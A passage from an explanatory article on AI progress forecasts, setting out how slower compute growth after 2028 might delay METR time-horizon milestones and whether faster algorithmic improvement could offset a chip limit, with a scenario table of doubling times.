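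They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

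More recent data make those dates less reliable. Tadepalli reports that in METR's updated tests, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, about 50% faster growth than the 196-day doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, only slightly above its longer-run pace, so compute growth alone doesn't explain the change. New training methods may have contributed, which would mean that algorithms depend less strictly on compute than the model assumes.

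### Whether better algorithms can outrun the chip limit

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It also argues that developers will run out of natural text to train on around the same time, and that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. If AI has not reached the crucial level by then, the post argues, getting there might take decades, because repeating the compute growth of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

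The opposing view is that algorithms improve quickly enough to make up the difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainty, that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. Counting operations also understates how much more useful chips are becoming. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. The added capacity helps a developer run more AI agents as researchers, but it does not necessarily make a large training run cheaper.

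The equation for the time horizon can express both positions. Suppose a developer's compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, roughly what the chip-supply table implies after 2027. The table below starts from today's doubling time of 131 days and algorithms that improve 3.5-fold a year. It also shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from a hypothetical 10 hours to one month of work (167 hours).

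| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic improvement per year | Time horizon doubles every | Years from 10 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (today) | 3.5 times | 131 days | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.9 times (slows with compute) | 262 days | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 3.5 times (unchanged) | 178 days | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 12 times (AI doubles the growth rate) | 108 days | 1.2 |

A chip limit therefore slows progress in the second and third rows but not in the last. The last row requires AI to double the growth rate of algorithmic improvement while compute for experiments grows more slowly. This is possible only if labour can replace much of that compute. The second row fits a case where it cannot, because new ideas need tests at nearly full scale.

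The third row is a reasonable starting point until there is better evidence, since past data support neither extreme. Whitfill and Wu hope to measure σ with randomised trials. A developer could give some research teams more AI assistance and others more chips, then compare how much each group improved its algorithms. To help forecast the effects of a chip shortage, the developer would also have to check whether improvements found in small experiments still work in the largest models.
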